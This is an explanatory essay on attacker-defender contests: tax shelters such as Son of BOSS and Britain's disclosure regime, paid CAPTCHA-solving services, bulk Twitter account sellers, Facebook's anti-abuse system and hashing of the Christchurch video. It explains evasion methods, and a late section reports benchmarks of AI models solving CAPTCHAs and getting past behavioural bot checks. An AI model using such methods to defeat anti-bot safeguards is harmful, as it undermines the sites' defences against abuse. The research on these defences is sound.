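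The largest providers have put more weight on the sender. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to prove which domain the mail comes from and to keep the share that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar proof-of-origin rules for its consumer mail service in May 2025. Spammers can meet the technical requirements as easily as legitimate businesses can. But once recipients complain, spammers lose the use of the domain and have to register another and build up its reputation before they can send in bulk again. They have to repeat this work for each domain they lose, and they can't avoid it by sharing a better text.

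## Mass-marketed tax shelters

Email providers can update their filters privately and without anyone's approval. Changing a tax code usually takes an act of the legislature, and anyone looking for the next gap can read the new wording. But a tax authority, unlike an email provider, can examine a transaction years later and recover the unpaid tax.

Tax avoidance closely fits the idea of an exploit. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, defines it as "using the tax law to get a tax advantage that Parliament never intended". *Tax avoidance* (2012), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, distinguishes it from evasion, which is illegal and involves fraud or concealment, and from ordinary tax planning, such as using a tax-free savings account. It can take years to establish which of these categories a scheme belongs to.

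### How promoters spread the cost

A promoter is a person or firm that designs a tax scheme and sells it to clients. Suppose a scheme costs £200,000 to design, including a lawyer's written opinion that it works. A contractor who could save £14,000 a year with it would never commission it alone. But a promoter who sells it to 1,000 contractors needs to recover only £200 from each. The promoter avoids free riding by charging each client. Large companies can save enough tax to justify designing their own arrangements, and according to the National Audit Office they don't usually sell them to others.

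Promoters can charge because a client needs more than the idea to use a shelter. Each client needs the right documents and often a partnership, a trust or a loan, which the promoter arranges. The client also wants a legal opinion to rely on if the tax authority objects. An opinion written for somebody else gives little protection, so a taxpayer can't simply reuse one the way a spammer can copy another spammer's wording for free. In Britain, the fee often includes a contribution to a fund for defending the scheme in court.

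### Son of BOSS

In the late 1990s and 2000, American law firms, accounting firms and investment banks sold a shelter called Son of BOSS, mainly to wealthy individuals. It was a successor to BOSS ("bond and option sales strategy"), which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had challenged in 1999.

The shelter exploited the rules on basis, which is roughly the amount that tax law treats an owner as having paid for an asset. An owner who sells for less than the basis has a loss, which can reduce the tax on other profits. The IRS's *Tax Avoidance Using Artificially High Basis* (2000), the notice that declared the shelter abusive, describes a version that used options. With illustrative amounts, it worked like this:

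1. An investor with a $20 million profit from another sale buys options for $20 million. At the same time he sells almost identical options for $19.9 million. What he might gain on one set he would mostly owe on the other, so the pair has cost him $100,000 and is worth about that much.
2. He transfers both sets to a partnership. He claims that the $20 million he paid raises his basis in the partnership, but that the basis doesn't fall when the partnership takes over his obligations on the options he sold.
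3. He sells his share of the partnership for about $100,000 and claims a loss of $19.9 million, which wipes out nearly all of the taxable profit.

Tax shelters sold by the accounting firm KPMG generated $11 billion of false losses, which cost the government at least $2.5 billion, or about 23 cents per dollar of false losses. At that rate, this investor would avoid about $4.5 million in tax.

In the notice, issued in August 2000, the IRS denied these losses without waiting for a new law. It relied on the principle that a deductible loss must reflect real economic consequences, and cited court decisions going back to 1935. The principle applied to past deals as well as future ones. The notice also covered "substantially similar" transactions, so a promoter couldn't avoid the notice by changing a detail.

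Some taxpayers used the shelter anyway. Tax Notes describes a court case over a version that investors entered after the notice. The IRS also had to find the people who had claimed the losses, which it did largely by getting lists of investors from promoters, going to court if necessary. In 90 days, it learned of at least 500 previously undisclosed transactions this way (IRS 2004). By May 2004 it knew of several thousand, which had understated tax by more than $6 billion before interest and penalties. Many had produced losses of $10 million to $50 million.

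That month the IRS offered a settlement. Investors had to give up the entire loss they had claimed and pay the tax with interest, but they could deduct the fees they had paid. According to the IRS's *Son of Boss Settlement Initiative*, those who had come forward under an earlier disclosure programme paid no penalty. The others paid 10%, or 20% if they had also used other listed shelters. Anyone who refused the offer faced a 40% penalty.

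More than 1,500 taxpayers applied by the June deadline, according to the IRS's *Strong Response to "Son of Boss" Settlement Initiative* (2004). By March 2005, the IRS had collected $3.2 billion from 1,165 of them, and it put the total number of participants at just over 1,800 (IRS 2005). The typical payment was almost $1 million, and one taxpayer paid more than $100 million. Four months later, the IRS's *Robust Response for Executive Stock Option Initiative* (2005) reported that the total collected had reached $3.7 billion, from more than 1,200 people. About 750 others had refused or failed to qualify, and more than 100 cases were in court. The settlement eventually brought in about $4 billion, including interest and penalties.

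A simple calculation shows why the investor lists mattered so much. Let T be the tax a client avoids, f the promoter's fee as a share of T, q the chance that the authority later denies the benefit, and p the penalty as a share of T. Leaving out interest and legal costs, the client expects to gain

T[1 − f − q(1 + p)],

which is positive if q < (1 − f)/(1 + p).

With a fee of 10% and a penalty of 10%, the shelter is worth buying unless the chance of denial exceeds 82%. Raising the penalty to 40% lowers that threshold only to 64%. A client who thinks the authority will probably never notice him can therefore ignore even a large penalty. Once the authority has a list with his name on it, the chance of denial is close to 100% and he loses money at either penalty rate.

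The IRS can deny a shelter's tax benefit later only within a time limit. Journal of Accountancy's *Son of BOSS Adjustment Timely for IRS* (2008) reports a ruling that gave the IRS six years to reopen a return, although other courts had disagreed. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that the limit in such cases is three years. Promoters can use up that time by withholding documents, as KPMG did.

### Making promoters disclose their schemes

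A tax authority that waits for tax returns learns about a scheme late. In Britain, a return could arrive more than 18 months after HMRC had identified the scheme, and by then thousands of people might have bought it. Compulsory disclosure is meant to shorten this delay and so reduce how long a scheme can be used. American rules on reportable transactions require taxpayers to declare certain deals, and require promoters to register shelters and keep lists of investors.

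The British regime, Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS), began in 2004. A promoter has to tell HMRC about a new scheme that has certain features. HMRC then issues a reference number, which every client has to put on their tax return. One official aim was to make schemes less profitable by closing them sooner.

DOTAS worked very fast in at least one case. On 5 March 2012 a promoter disclosed a scheme that used a property business to create artificial losses. Eight days later, ministers announced a change in the law, effective immediately. HMRC estimated that tens of millions of pounds were at risk by the time it heard of the scheme, and that the eventual loss would have been much larger without the change.

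By the spring of 2012, promoters had disclosed 2,289 schemes, and Parliament had made 93 changes to the law to reduce avoidance, though some of these might have happened without the disclosure rules (DOTAS). The National Audit Office could not tell whether this was good value, because HMRC didn't record what it spent on tackling avoidance. But HMRC estimated that about 300 staff were investigating schemes used by individuals and small businesses, and that their work brought in an extra £400 million in 2011–12.

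Many of the changes to tax law were narrow. HMRC counted 82 variants of one scheme, in which partnerships created artificial losses for their members. When the government acted against these partnerships in March 2007, promoters moved to schemes based on tax relief for interest payments. Each change also made the tax code longer, and some opened new gaps.

Changing the law quickly didn't resolve the cases of people who had already used a scheme. In August 2012, HMRC had 41,000 open avoidance cases involving individuals and smaller companies, most between one and five years old. It had won 51 of the 60 court cases decided since April 2010, but at that pace it could never try every user separately. Meanwhile, users kept the money. They would owe interest if they lost, but the delay helped their cash flow and made the schemes easier to sell.

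The government later removed this advantage with accelerated payments, which require users of a disclosed scheme to pay the disputed tax before the case ends. This also gives promoters a stronger reason not to disclose, since disclosure can trigger the demand for payment.

### Specific rules and general standards

The Department of the Treasury (1999) complained that Congress and the administration kept responding to individual tax shelters after the fact, and called for a generic solution. The alternative to banning each scheme separately is a standard, such as a requirement that a transaction have a real economic purpose. A standard has a wider update scope because it can cover schemes designed after it came into force. American judges developed the economic substance doctrine for this purpose, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Britain adopted a general anti-abuse rule in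 2013, which is also a standard despite its name.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards in law. A rule settles in advance what the law forbids, so lawmakers have to do most of the work before anyone acts. A standard leaves much of that work to the people who must interpret it and the judges who later apply it. Rules are therefore usually more expensive to write, and standards more expensive to apply. The more often the conduct occurs, the more likely a rule is to be cheaper overall, because it only has to be written once.

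A rule that costs W more to write than a standard, but k less to apply in each case, is cheaper overall when there are more than W/k cases. Suppose W is £1 million and k is £5,000, so that the rule is cheaper above 200 cases. The partnership loss schemes had about 14,000 users, so a single rule that stopped them all would have been far cheaper than a standard. But if each of the 82 variants needed its own rule, each rule would cover only about 170 users on average, and the standard would be slightly cheaper.

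Mass marketing can also make a standard cheaper to apply, because the clients of one promoter have nearly identical arrangements. HMRC tried to exploit this by taking a few "lead cases" to court and using the results against the other users. When this works, a court applies the standard once for hundreds of people. However, HMRC couldn't always extend a ruling to them, and it began asking tribunals to order in advance that the result would bind similar cases.

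Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a precise rule than a broad one because they can more easily find out what it requires. This helps people who want to comply, but a promoter can use the same clarity to see which step of a scheme to change. Companies that write instructions for AI classifiers in ordinary language face a similar choice between precise and broad rules.

The main objection to standards is that they burden honest taxpayers, who may have to pay for advice or give up legitimate transactions because they can't tell what is allowed. These are the false positives of tax law, and they add to the running cost of a standard even if no court ever applies it to an honest person. A review led by the barrister Graham Aaronson took this objection seriously, advising against a broad anti-avoidance rule for Britain and recommending one limited to abusive arrangements.

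Supporters of a narrow standard reply that most people don't have to interpret it. Someone who opens a tax-free savings account or transfers an asset to a spouse is using the law as Parliament intended. The uncertainty falls mainly on people whose arrangements make little sense apart from the tax saving, and they can avoid it by not entering into those arrangements.

This reply is persuasive when the worst outcome is paying the tax with interest and a penalty, but less so when a mistake is a crime. In 2025 the British government proposed to ban the promotion of arrangements with "no realistic prospect of success", and to make breaches a strict liability offence, which requires no proof of intent. In Tax Adviser's *Finance Bill 2025-26*, the Chartered Institute of Taxation, a professional body, supported action against promoters but objected that the government hadn't consulted adequately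 on the ban. An honest adviser has to predict what a court will think of an arrangement, and could be prosecuted for getting it wrong.

### Penalties on promoters

Stopping a promoter can cut off the supply of a shelter to all its users, while penalizing a client removes only one. In August 2005, KPMG admitted to fraud over four shelters, two of which belonged to the Son of BOSS family. According to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005), the firm also admitted that its opinion letters contained false claims and that it had deliberately hidden the shelters from the IRS. Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal charge and later drop it if KPMG met their conditions.

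The $456 million that KPMG agreed to pay had three parts:

| Amount | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| $128 million | Fees that KPMG had earned on the four shelters |
| $100 million | Failure to register the shelters |
| $228 million | Tax the IRS could no longer collect because KPMG's delay in handing over documents had let the time limit expire |

The total was about three and a half times the fees. A firm that expected to pay this much if caught would lose money on average once the chance of being caught exceeded 28%, even if designing and selling the shelters cost it nothing. For a client with a 10% fee and a 40% penalty, the threshold was 64%. The agreement also barred KPMG from selling pre-packaged tax products and restricted fees that didn't depend on hours worked. KPMG had charged clients a percentage of the loss they wanted, so its income from one design had grown with every sale.

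British penalties were much smaller. Between 2004 and 2012, HMRC obtained 11 penalties against promoters for failing to disclose schemes, each for £5,000, then the maximum. They totalled £55,000, while the schemes HMRC was investigating put £10.2 billion of tax at risk among individuals and smaller companies. A promoter could also escape the penalty with a legal opinion that the scheme didn't need disclosing, which counted as a "reasonable excuse".

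Parliament has since raised the penalties. By the end of 2024, HMRC had imposed 21 penalties totalling more than £41 million on promoters who ignored orders to stop selling a scheme. The Finance Act 2026 bans the promotion of certain schemes. According to RegFollower, a tax news service, the maximum civil penalty is £1 million plus £5,000 for each participant, with criminal prosecution as an alternative. A promoter can spread a fixed fine over more clients, as he spreads the cost of the scheme, but a charge per participant grows with every sale. With 1,000 clients, the maximum would be £6 million.

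The measures also include promoter action notices, which order other businesses, mainly banks, insurers and social media companies, to stop supplying a promoter who has broken a ban (HMRC, *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance schemes*, 2025). A promoter, like the shops that spammers advertised, may find it harder to replace a bank than a scheme.

### Whether disclosure reduced avoidance

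Eight years after DOTAS began, the National Audit Office found no evidence that people were using fewer schemes. Promoters were still disclosing more than 100 new schemes a year, and taxpayers reported about 10,000 uses a year on their returns. Reported use had risen partly because the regime had expanded to more taxes and required people to report a scheme in every year they benefited from it. But the number of returns declaring partnership loss schemes also rose, from 337 in 2005–06 to more than 2,000 in 2011–12, while HMRC was openly investigating those schemes.

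The most favourable evidence from that period is HMRC's own 2009 evaluation, which estimated that disclosure had brought in an extra £225 million to £650 million a year. Tax advisers also told the auditors that changes in the law had reduced opportunities for avoidance. Large accounting firms had become less active, and small specialist firms had taken over more of the market.

The annual tax loss from schemes sold to individuals has since fallen from £1.5 billion in 2005–06 to about £0.5 billion, according to HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025). Later that year, the tax researcher Lewis (2025) cited a newer HMRC estimate of around £200 million. The number of users has fallen less clearly. It declined from a peak in 2017–18 to about 31,000 individuals in 2020–21, according to ICAEW's *HMRC releases tax avoidance scheme summary*, but HMRC's figure for 2022–23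 was about 36,000. A loss of £0.5 billion spread over 36,000 users is about £14,000 each. Most of the remaining schemes disguise workers' pay as loans or other untaxed payments.

New disclosures have fallen by more than 95% since 2005–06, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Tax Avoidance*. The minister took this as a sign that the market had shrunk, but disclosures also fall when promoters hide their schemes. HMRC had used powers from 2021 to force 48 schemes into the register, and cited the decline in disclosures as a reason to consider making non-disclosure a crime.

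It is hard to say how much of the fall in lost tax is due to disclosure, because accelerated payments, court victories and heavier penalties on promoters came over the same period, and public attitudes may also have changed. Disclosure alone was probably not enough, since the auditors saw no decline in the first eight years. But it gave HMRC early warning and the names of users, and the later measures relied on both.

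By 2025, HMRC believed that only 20 to 30 promoters remained active, some of them offshore. The Chartered Institute of Taxation doubted that the new powers would have much effect on promoters abroad, and HMRC expected the measures to raise negligible revenue. HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) reports £59.2 billion in unpaid tax, of which marketed avoidance now makes up less than 1%. In the United States, the IRS is still adding to its list of abusive transactions. Recent additions include certain charitable trust arrangements, according to a headline in the Journal of Accountancy.

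## CAPTCHAs and bulk accounts on large platforms

Unlike tax authorities, webmail providers and social networks often don't know who their users are. Anyone can open an account for free, and one person can open thousands under invented names. Closing an account achieves little, because its owner can open another. Platforms have therefore looked for ways to make each new account cost something.

A CAPTCHA is a short test that a website sets before it lets a visitor open an account or post a comment. It should be easy for people and hard for computers to solve, but easy for computers to generate and grade. In the 2000s, most sites had visitors type the letters shown in a distorted image.

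A CAPTCHA adds time to the creation of every account. If it takes 14 seconds, someone who opens one account hardly notices, but someone who opens 10,000 needs 39 hours. Attackers can't save time by sharing answers, as they can share most exploits, because each answer works only once. But they can pay other people to solve the CAPTCHAs.

### What a solved CAPTCHA costs

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied the market for CAPTCHA answers as both customers and workers. They bought answers from eight services, for up to four months each. These services pass images to paid workers and return the answers. The researchers collected images from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA, which supplies tests to many other sites. Every five minutes, they sent one of these images to every service. They also signed up as workers on two of the job sites behind the services.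 They didn't want to solve CAPTCHAs for spammers, so they sent each image back to the same service as paying customers.

The services charged between $1 and $20 per 1,000 answers. The median response took 14 seconds, which is fast enough for most sites, and all but one service got 86% to 89% of the answers right. Price did not reliably predict quality. One service with a list price of $1 usually answered in under ten seconds when the researchers bid $2 for priority. Another charged $6.50 and got a fifth of its answers wrong.

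Anyone who can recognise letters and digits can solve CAPTCHAs over the internet, so employers moved the work to wherever wages were lowest. In 2007 workers could earn as much as $10 per 1,000 images, but by 2010 a common rate was 75 cents. The hundred highest earners on one job site averaged $106 a month at the start of December 2009. A month later, after the site changed its bonuses, they averaged $47. Together, the services could solve roughly a million CAPTCHAs a day.

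### Why software lost to paid workers

A program that reads CAPTCHAs may not be cheaper than paying workers to solve them. It costs almost nothing to run, but someone has to write it first, and a website can make it useless by changing its images.

Xrumer is a $540 program for posting spam on forums. In October 2008, a new version could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of four major forum packages. The makers of those packages changed their images, and by June 2010 Xrumer could solve only one of the four. By then its author had added a way to forward images to human solvers. Another program, written as a demonstration, could solve 18% of the reCAPTCHA images in use in late 2009. Reports of it appeared that December, and by late January reCAPTCHA had switched to images the program wasn't built to solve.

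Motoyama and colleagues calculated when such a program would be cheaper than hiring workers. Suppose it costs $10,000 to write and gets 30% of its answers right. Workers paid 50 cents per 1,000 would supply 20 million correct answers for the same money, so the program has to make more than 65 million attempts before it saves anything.

At a million answers a day, the whole industry would have taken almost three weeks to sell that many, even if every customer had wanted the same type of CAPTCHA. On one of the job sites, reCAPTCHA made up 38% of the images. At that share, selling that many reCAPTCHA answers would have taken more than seven weeks, but reCAPTCHA changed its images within six weeks.

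Websites could often tell when someone was using a program to solve their CAPTCHAs, because the overall success rate shifted. Some kept replacement images ready for when this happened. The owner of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried software but found it "a big waste of time" because each new program stopped working too soon.

A spam filter has to recognise new wordings that spammers produce, whereas with CAPTCHAs the attacker's program has to recognise new images that the website produces. Producing a variant is usually much easier than recognising one, so a small update by the website can make a large investment by the attacker worthless.

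Paid workers had no such investment to lose, since they could read a new style of distorted letters about as well as any other visitor. They had more trouble with a different kind of task. For 12 days, the researchers submitted a test that asked workers to pick out the cats among 12 pictures of cats and dogs. The most expensive service got 40% right on average and improved as its workers learned. The next best got 20%, and most of the others got less than 7%.

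The workers' difficulty protected websites only briefly. Microsoft began using a test of this kind on one of its own sites in December 2009. Less than six weeks later, one of the services added the test to its price list at $4 per 1,000, twice its normal rate. The service got 46.5% right.

### What the extra cost achieves

The security news site Krebs on Security (2012) concluded that CAPTCHAs would remain ineffective against automated sign-ups as long as people were willing to solve them for pennies a day. Motoyama and colleagues agreed that CAPTCHAs don't keep determined attackers out, but thought the better measure was how much they reduce attackers' profit. Using the study of the Storm botnet, they estimated a spammer's revenue at about a thousandth of a cent per message. At $1 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, a spammer has to send 100 messages from a new webmail account to recover the cost of its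 CAPTCHA, and loses money if the provider closes the account sooner.

A provider can therefore save its more expensive checks for accounts that are about to become profitable. By 2010 Google was asking some new users to confirm their accounts by text message, but only after a warning sign such as several sign-ups from one internet address. Gmail accounts had typically sold for $8 per 1,000 on the underground market. Anecdotal evidence suggests they were hard to find at any price after the change.

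### The market in Twitter accounts

Many spammers buy accounts in bulk instead of opening them themselves. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The purchases cost a little over $5,000, according to Krebs on Security (2013). Prices ranged from 1 to 20 cents per account, with a median of 4 cents, and individual sellers rarely changed theirs. Sellers delivered 70% of orders within a day. Some cheated their customers, and one tried to sell the researchers the same 1,000 accounts three times.

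The sellers had found a way around each of Twitter's checks. Twitter showed a CAPTCHA only when several sign-ups came from the same internet address. The sellers used addresses in 164 countries, probably those of infected computers, and had to solve a CAPTCHA for only 35% of the accounts. They failed in 92% of their attempts to solve one, but kept trying until enough succeeded. They confirmed email addresses using webmail accounts that cost about half a cent each in bulk.

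The prices show how much each check added to an attacker's costs. Twitter accounts cost 3 cents on average without a confirmed email address and 4.7 cents with one. Sellers advertised Facebook accounts for 10 cents, or 45 cents to $1.50 with a confirmed phone number. The researchers had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, so they couldn't check whether the Facebook offers were genuine. At 2010 prices, a solved CAPTCHA added only a tenth or a fifth of a cent. Phone checks are much more effective by this measure, but they are also a greater burden on ordinary users, some of whom have no phone or don't want to give out their number.

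Until then, Twitter had mostly waited for accounts to misbehave before suspending them. The sellers' accounts did nothing until somebody bought them, so Twitter caught only 8% of those the researchers bought and left idle. Half had been in stock for at least a month. Sellers advertised older accounts as better, because platforms require stronger evidence before closing one.

The purchases gave the researchers a large set of known fraudulent accounts. Sellers had created them with programs, which left patterns. For example, a program might always build a username from a first name and some random characters, or fill in the sign-up form within a second. The researchers used these patterns to build a classifier and ran it on every account opened in the previous year.

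The classifier flagged several million accounts. It recognised 95% of the accounts the researchers had bought, and almost all the flagged accounts they checked by hand were fraudulent. Several sellers seemed to use the same software or to resell each other's stock, so a pattern learned from one seller often matched accounts from others. This sharing had saved the sellers work, but it also meant that Twitter's update affected more of their accounts.

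Twitter suspended the accounts in batches of 10,000 and 100,000, then suspended the rest. It counted appeals along the way to check whether it was suspending real users. The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more accounts from the ten sellers with the largest stocks, and 90% arrived already suspended. At 4 cents each, a buyer would have paid 40 cents per working account, unless the seller replaced the suspended ones. One seller replied that everyone in the business had lost their stock and he didn't know what Twitter had done.

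Two weeks later, only 54% of the accounts in a new order arrived suspended, which brought the cost of a working account down to about 9 cents. List prices had not risen noticeably. Twitter had destroyed the sellers' stock, but they still had their programs and their supply of email and internet addresses. Rebuilding must have been cheap, since all 27 sellers together had earned no more than $459,000 from Twitter accounts in a year. Thomas and colleagues had designed the classifier for past sign-ups, which sellers could no longer change. For a lasting effect, they recommended catching accounts at sign-up and making them more expensive to open.

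### The four-phase cycle at Facebook

Twitter's sellers recovered in two weeks, but on Facebook an attacker could change tactics within hours. Three of the company's engineers describe its defences in *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011). They divide the contest into four phases, which repeat:

| Phase | What happens | What the defender wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | The attack runs and nobody has noticed it | A shorter phase |
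| Detect | The defender has noticed it and is preparing a response | A shorter phase |
| Defence | The response works, but the attacker doesn't know yet | A longer phase |
| Mutate | The attacker knows and is looking for a way around the response | A longer phase |

The attacker wants the opposite in every phase. The first two phases make up the exploit's lifetime. During the third, the attacker wastes effort on an exploit that no longer works.

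Suppose the Attack and Detect phases together last 12 hours, Defence two hours and Mutate ten. Attacks then succeed half the time. If the defender can keep the attacker unaware of the defence for 26 hours instead of two, attacks succeed only a quarter of the time, even though the defender detects them no faster.

Speed still matters because attacks on a social network can grow exponentially. In one phishing attack, the attackers used stolen accounts to send people to a fake login page, where they stole more accounts to send from. Facebook's system detected the attack in its eighth hour. Stein and colleagues would accept a less accurate classifier to respond sooner. In their example, a 2% false positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

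They also recommend choosing signals that are expensive for the attacker to change, even if other signals identify the current attack more accurately. When Facebook blocked phishing messages by their wording, attackers inserted punctuation and images. When it blocked them by the sender's internet address, attackers had to send them through networks of other people's computers.

Facebook's engineers put much of their work into making updates easier. Adding a signal had once required writing, reviewing and testing new code, then installing it on thousands of machines. They designed a small programming language that let staff add a signal or a rule while the system was running. They could measure whether a rule worked by leaving it off for a small group of users and comparing the results.

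Facebook's system took substantial resources to run. In March 2011 it made 25 billion checks a day, with peaks of 650,000 a second. It checked every action in which a user read or posted something, and had to answer within a twentieth of a second when a user was waiting. Even one mistake per million checks would affect 25,000 legitimate actions a day. According to The Next Web, a team of 30 people oversaw the system, and Facebook reported that spam had fallen below 4% of messages.

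### Hiding what gave the attacker away

An attacker who knows at once which attempts failed can work out why. In Lowd and Meek's simulation, a spammer who could test messages against the filter needed to add far fewer words to get past it. A defender can make gaps harder to find by delaying this feedback or making it vague or false.

Facebook gave suspected phishers false feedback by letting them see the messages they had sent while hiding those messages from their targets. This stops the harm at once and prolongs the Defence phase. An attacker can check by sending a copy to a second account he controls, so the defender also has to identify these test accounts and give them false feedback as well.

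Some platforms delay bans or issue them in batches. If a seller's accounts are banned a month after he created them, he can't easily tell which of his habits led to their detection. But the attack continues while the defender waits. Suppose an exploit normally works for five days, and attackers then need another five to find the next one. If the defender waits two more days before responding, each exploit works for seven. The delay reduces the total harm only if it lengthens the search for the next exploit to more than seven days.

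Banning accounts in batches also delays what sellers learn from the bans, but doesn't prevent them from learning it. Once the bans arrive, a seller can compare the banned accounts with the survivors. The 5% of accounts that Twitter's classifier missed may have given sellers a clue to how it detected the rest. A delayed ban therefore works best when it catches nearly every account, or when accounts cost enough that the seller can't afford many experiments.

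Vague error messages and secret signals involve less delay. A spammer learns less from a notice that "something went wrong" than from one that names the blocked link, but an innocent user who gets the vague notice can't fix the problem. Thomas and colleagues published the general method behind their classifier but withheld the list of sign-up steps it checked.

Critics object that a filter relying on secret signals fails once those signals become known. Cryptographers try to design systems that remain secure even if an enemy knows everything except a key, which the owner can quickly replace. The filter has no such key. A former employee can reveal the signals, or a patient tester can work them out, and the information then spreads as easily as any other exploit.

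Defenders can reply that secrecy only has to delay attackers. If the signals leak, defenders are no worse off than if they had published them from the start, provided they haven't neglected their other defences. Some signals also remain useful when everyone knows them. Phishers knew that Facebook checked internet addresses, and they still had to find new ones.

The objection is harder to answer for users whom the system wrongly blocks. They can't dispute evidence they haven't seen, and if the platform silently hides their messages, they may not even know there is anything to appeal. Twitter showed that a platform can allow appeals without revealing its signals. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts appealed, and staff judged 93% of those appeals to be fraudulent, which left about 58 mistakes per million suspensions. The true number may be higher, because this excludes anyone who gave up without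 appealing. Still, keeping the reasons for a decision secret seems easier to defend than keeping the decision itself secret, at least once the immediate attack is over.

### CAPTCHAs in 2025 and 2026

More than a quarter of the million most popular websites use CAPTCHAs, most of them visual, according to *Robot Visions* (2026). General-purpose AI models can now solve many of them. In May 2025 the best AI agents were still far behind people, who solved 93.3% of the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025). A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten other types of CAPTCHA. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of the plain versions and 62% of the harder ones. The two tests used different puzzles, so the figures don't measure the rate of progress.

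AI models weaken the advantage that websites had in 2010. A program written for one type of CAPTCHA became useless when the site changed its images, but a general model can attempt the new ones without anyone writing a new program. Attackers mostly no longer need to make the large fixed investment that a site's update used to wipe out.

Solving CAPTCHAs with AI was not especially cheap, however. An earlier system described in *Robot Visions* solved 60.7% of them at 2.4 cents per attempt, or about 4 cents per correct answer, while the cheapest human services charged a tenth of a cent in 2010. *COGNITION* (2025) puts the expected cost per success at less than 10 cents for the types that models solve well, and 10 to 100 times as much for six harder types. Unless wages have risen a great deal since 2010, AI has not undercut paid workers at these prices, though a given model tends to get cheaper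 to run over time.

Websites can respond with puzzles that current models find difficult. In a test of new designs in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), people solved 98.8% of the puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9% at a total cost of about $3,122. These puzzles may protect a site until better models arrive, but they do little against paid workers, who can solve them like any other visitor. In 2010, customers paid less than half a cent for a solution to a picture test that took workers 39 seconds. If ordinary visitors can pass a CAPTCHA, an attacker can get past it by paying for about half a minute of low-wage work.

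Sites therefore rely more than before on evidence other than the answer. Some check how the visitor solved the puzzle, for instance whether the mouse moved as a person would move it. When Song and colleagues added checks of this kind, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to about 24% on the same types of puzzle, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%. They ran their tests on a simulated site with models not trained to imitate human movements, so a determined attacker might do better. Other systems drop the puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, gives each visitor a risk score, and the website decides how to use it. Many sites still ask suspicious visitors to confirm by phone.

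A growing number of visitors are AI agents that legitimate customers have sent to fill in a form or buy a ticket. A CAPTCHA that stops every bot will block these agents too, and for a shop that wants these customers' business, each blocked agent is a false positive.

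## The Christchurch video

CAPTCHAs and phone checks slow down someone who needs thousands of accounts, but they do little against a person who posts one forbidden video from his everyday account. To stop him, a platform has to recognise the video itself, including altered copies.

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. The company published its first figures in Sonderby's *Update on New Zealand* (2019). The live broadcast drew fewer than 200 views, and the first report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. By then the video had about 4,000 views, and a user of the message board 8chan had already posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

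In the first 24 hours, Facebook caught about 1.5 million copies, or 17 a second. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload and removed the other 300,000 or so after they appeared. Facebook didn't say how often people watched those 300,000. If each was viewed only once, together they had 75 times as many views as the original. Facebook later put its total at 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*.

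### How a platform recognises a copy

Platforms recognise copies by their hashes, which are fingerprints like those that mail providers use against spam. Exact hashes almost never produce false matches, but they change completely if anything in the file changes. A copy with a single altered pixel, or one saved in another format, no longer matches, so an update that adds one exact hash stops only one version of the video.

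A perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar codes. In a simple version, the program shrinks a frame of the video to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares. It writes a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the rest, giving a 64-digit code. Altering one pixel hardly affects the brightness of its square, so the code usually stays the same. Adding a logo in the corner might change four digits.

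To compare two pictures, the program counts the digits in which their codes differ. It reports a match if this count, called the distance, is no greater than a chosen threshold. For a video, it can compare many frames in order, so a shortened clip still matches part of the original.

The choice of threshold trades missed copies against false positives. Suppose that a platform receives 1,000 altered copies of a forbidden video in a day, along with a million unrelated videos. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

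| Threshold | Copies missed | Unrelated videos matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 digits | 400 | 1 |
| 8 digits | 200 | 10 |
| 12 digits | 100 | 200 |
| 16 digits | 50 | 5,000 |

Raising the threshold from 8 to 12 catches another 100 copies and adds 190 false positives. Raising it from 12 to 16 catches only 50 more copies and adds 4,800 false positives. If a person spends a minute checking each match, the daily work grows from about 18 hours at a threshold of 12 to 99 hours at 16.

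The best threshold also depends on how many copies people are uploading. In this example, 82% of the matches at a threshold of 12 are real copies. That share would rise to 99% if there were 20,000 copies instead of 1,000, and fall to 4% if there were only ten. A platform can therefore reasonably use a looser threshold, or skip human review, while an attack video is spreading and return to stricter settings afterwards.

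YouTube made a similar choice after Christchurch, when people were at times uploading a new copy of the video every second. In KETR's interview *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings* (2019), Neal Mohan said that a few hours into the incident the company began removing everything its algorithms flagged, without waiting for human reviewers. YouTube knew this would catch legitimate news reports and left news organisations to appeal. It removed tens of thousands of videos and closed hundreds of accounts created to promote or glorify the killer, according to The Hill's *YouTube removed 'tens of thousands' of videos after New Zealand shooting*. TheWrap's *YouTube Blocked 1 Video Upload Per Second of New Zealand Mosque Shooting* reported that YouTube also temporarily stopped users from searching for the video. This made every version harder to find, including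 those YouTube couldn't recognise.

Some copies differ too much from the original for any workable threshold to catch. If someone films a television screen with a phone, the angle, edges and brightness all change. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 32 of 64 digits on average, so a threshold loose enough to catch the worst phone recordings would also match many innocent videos.

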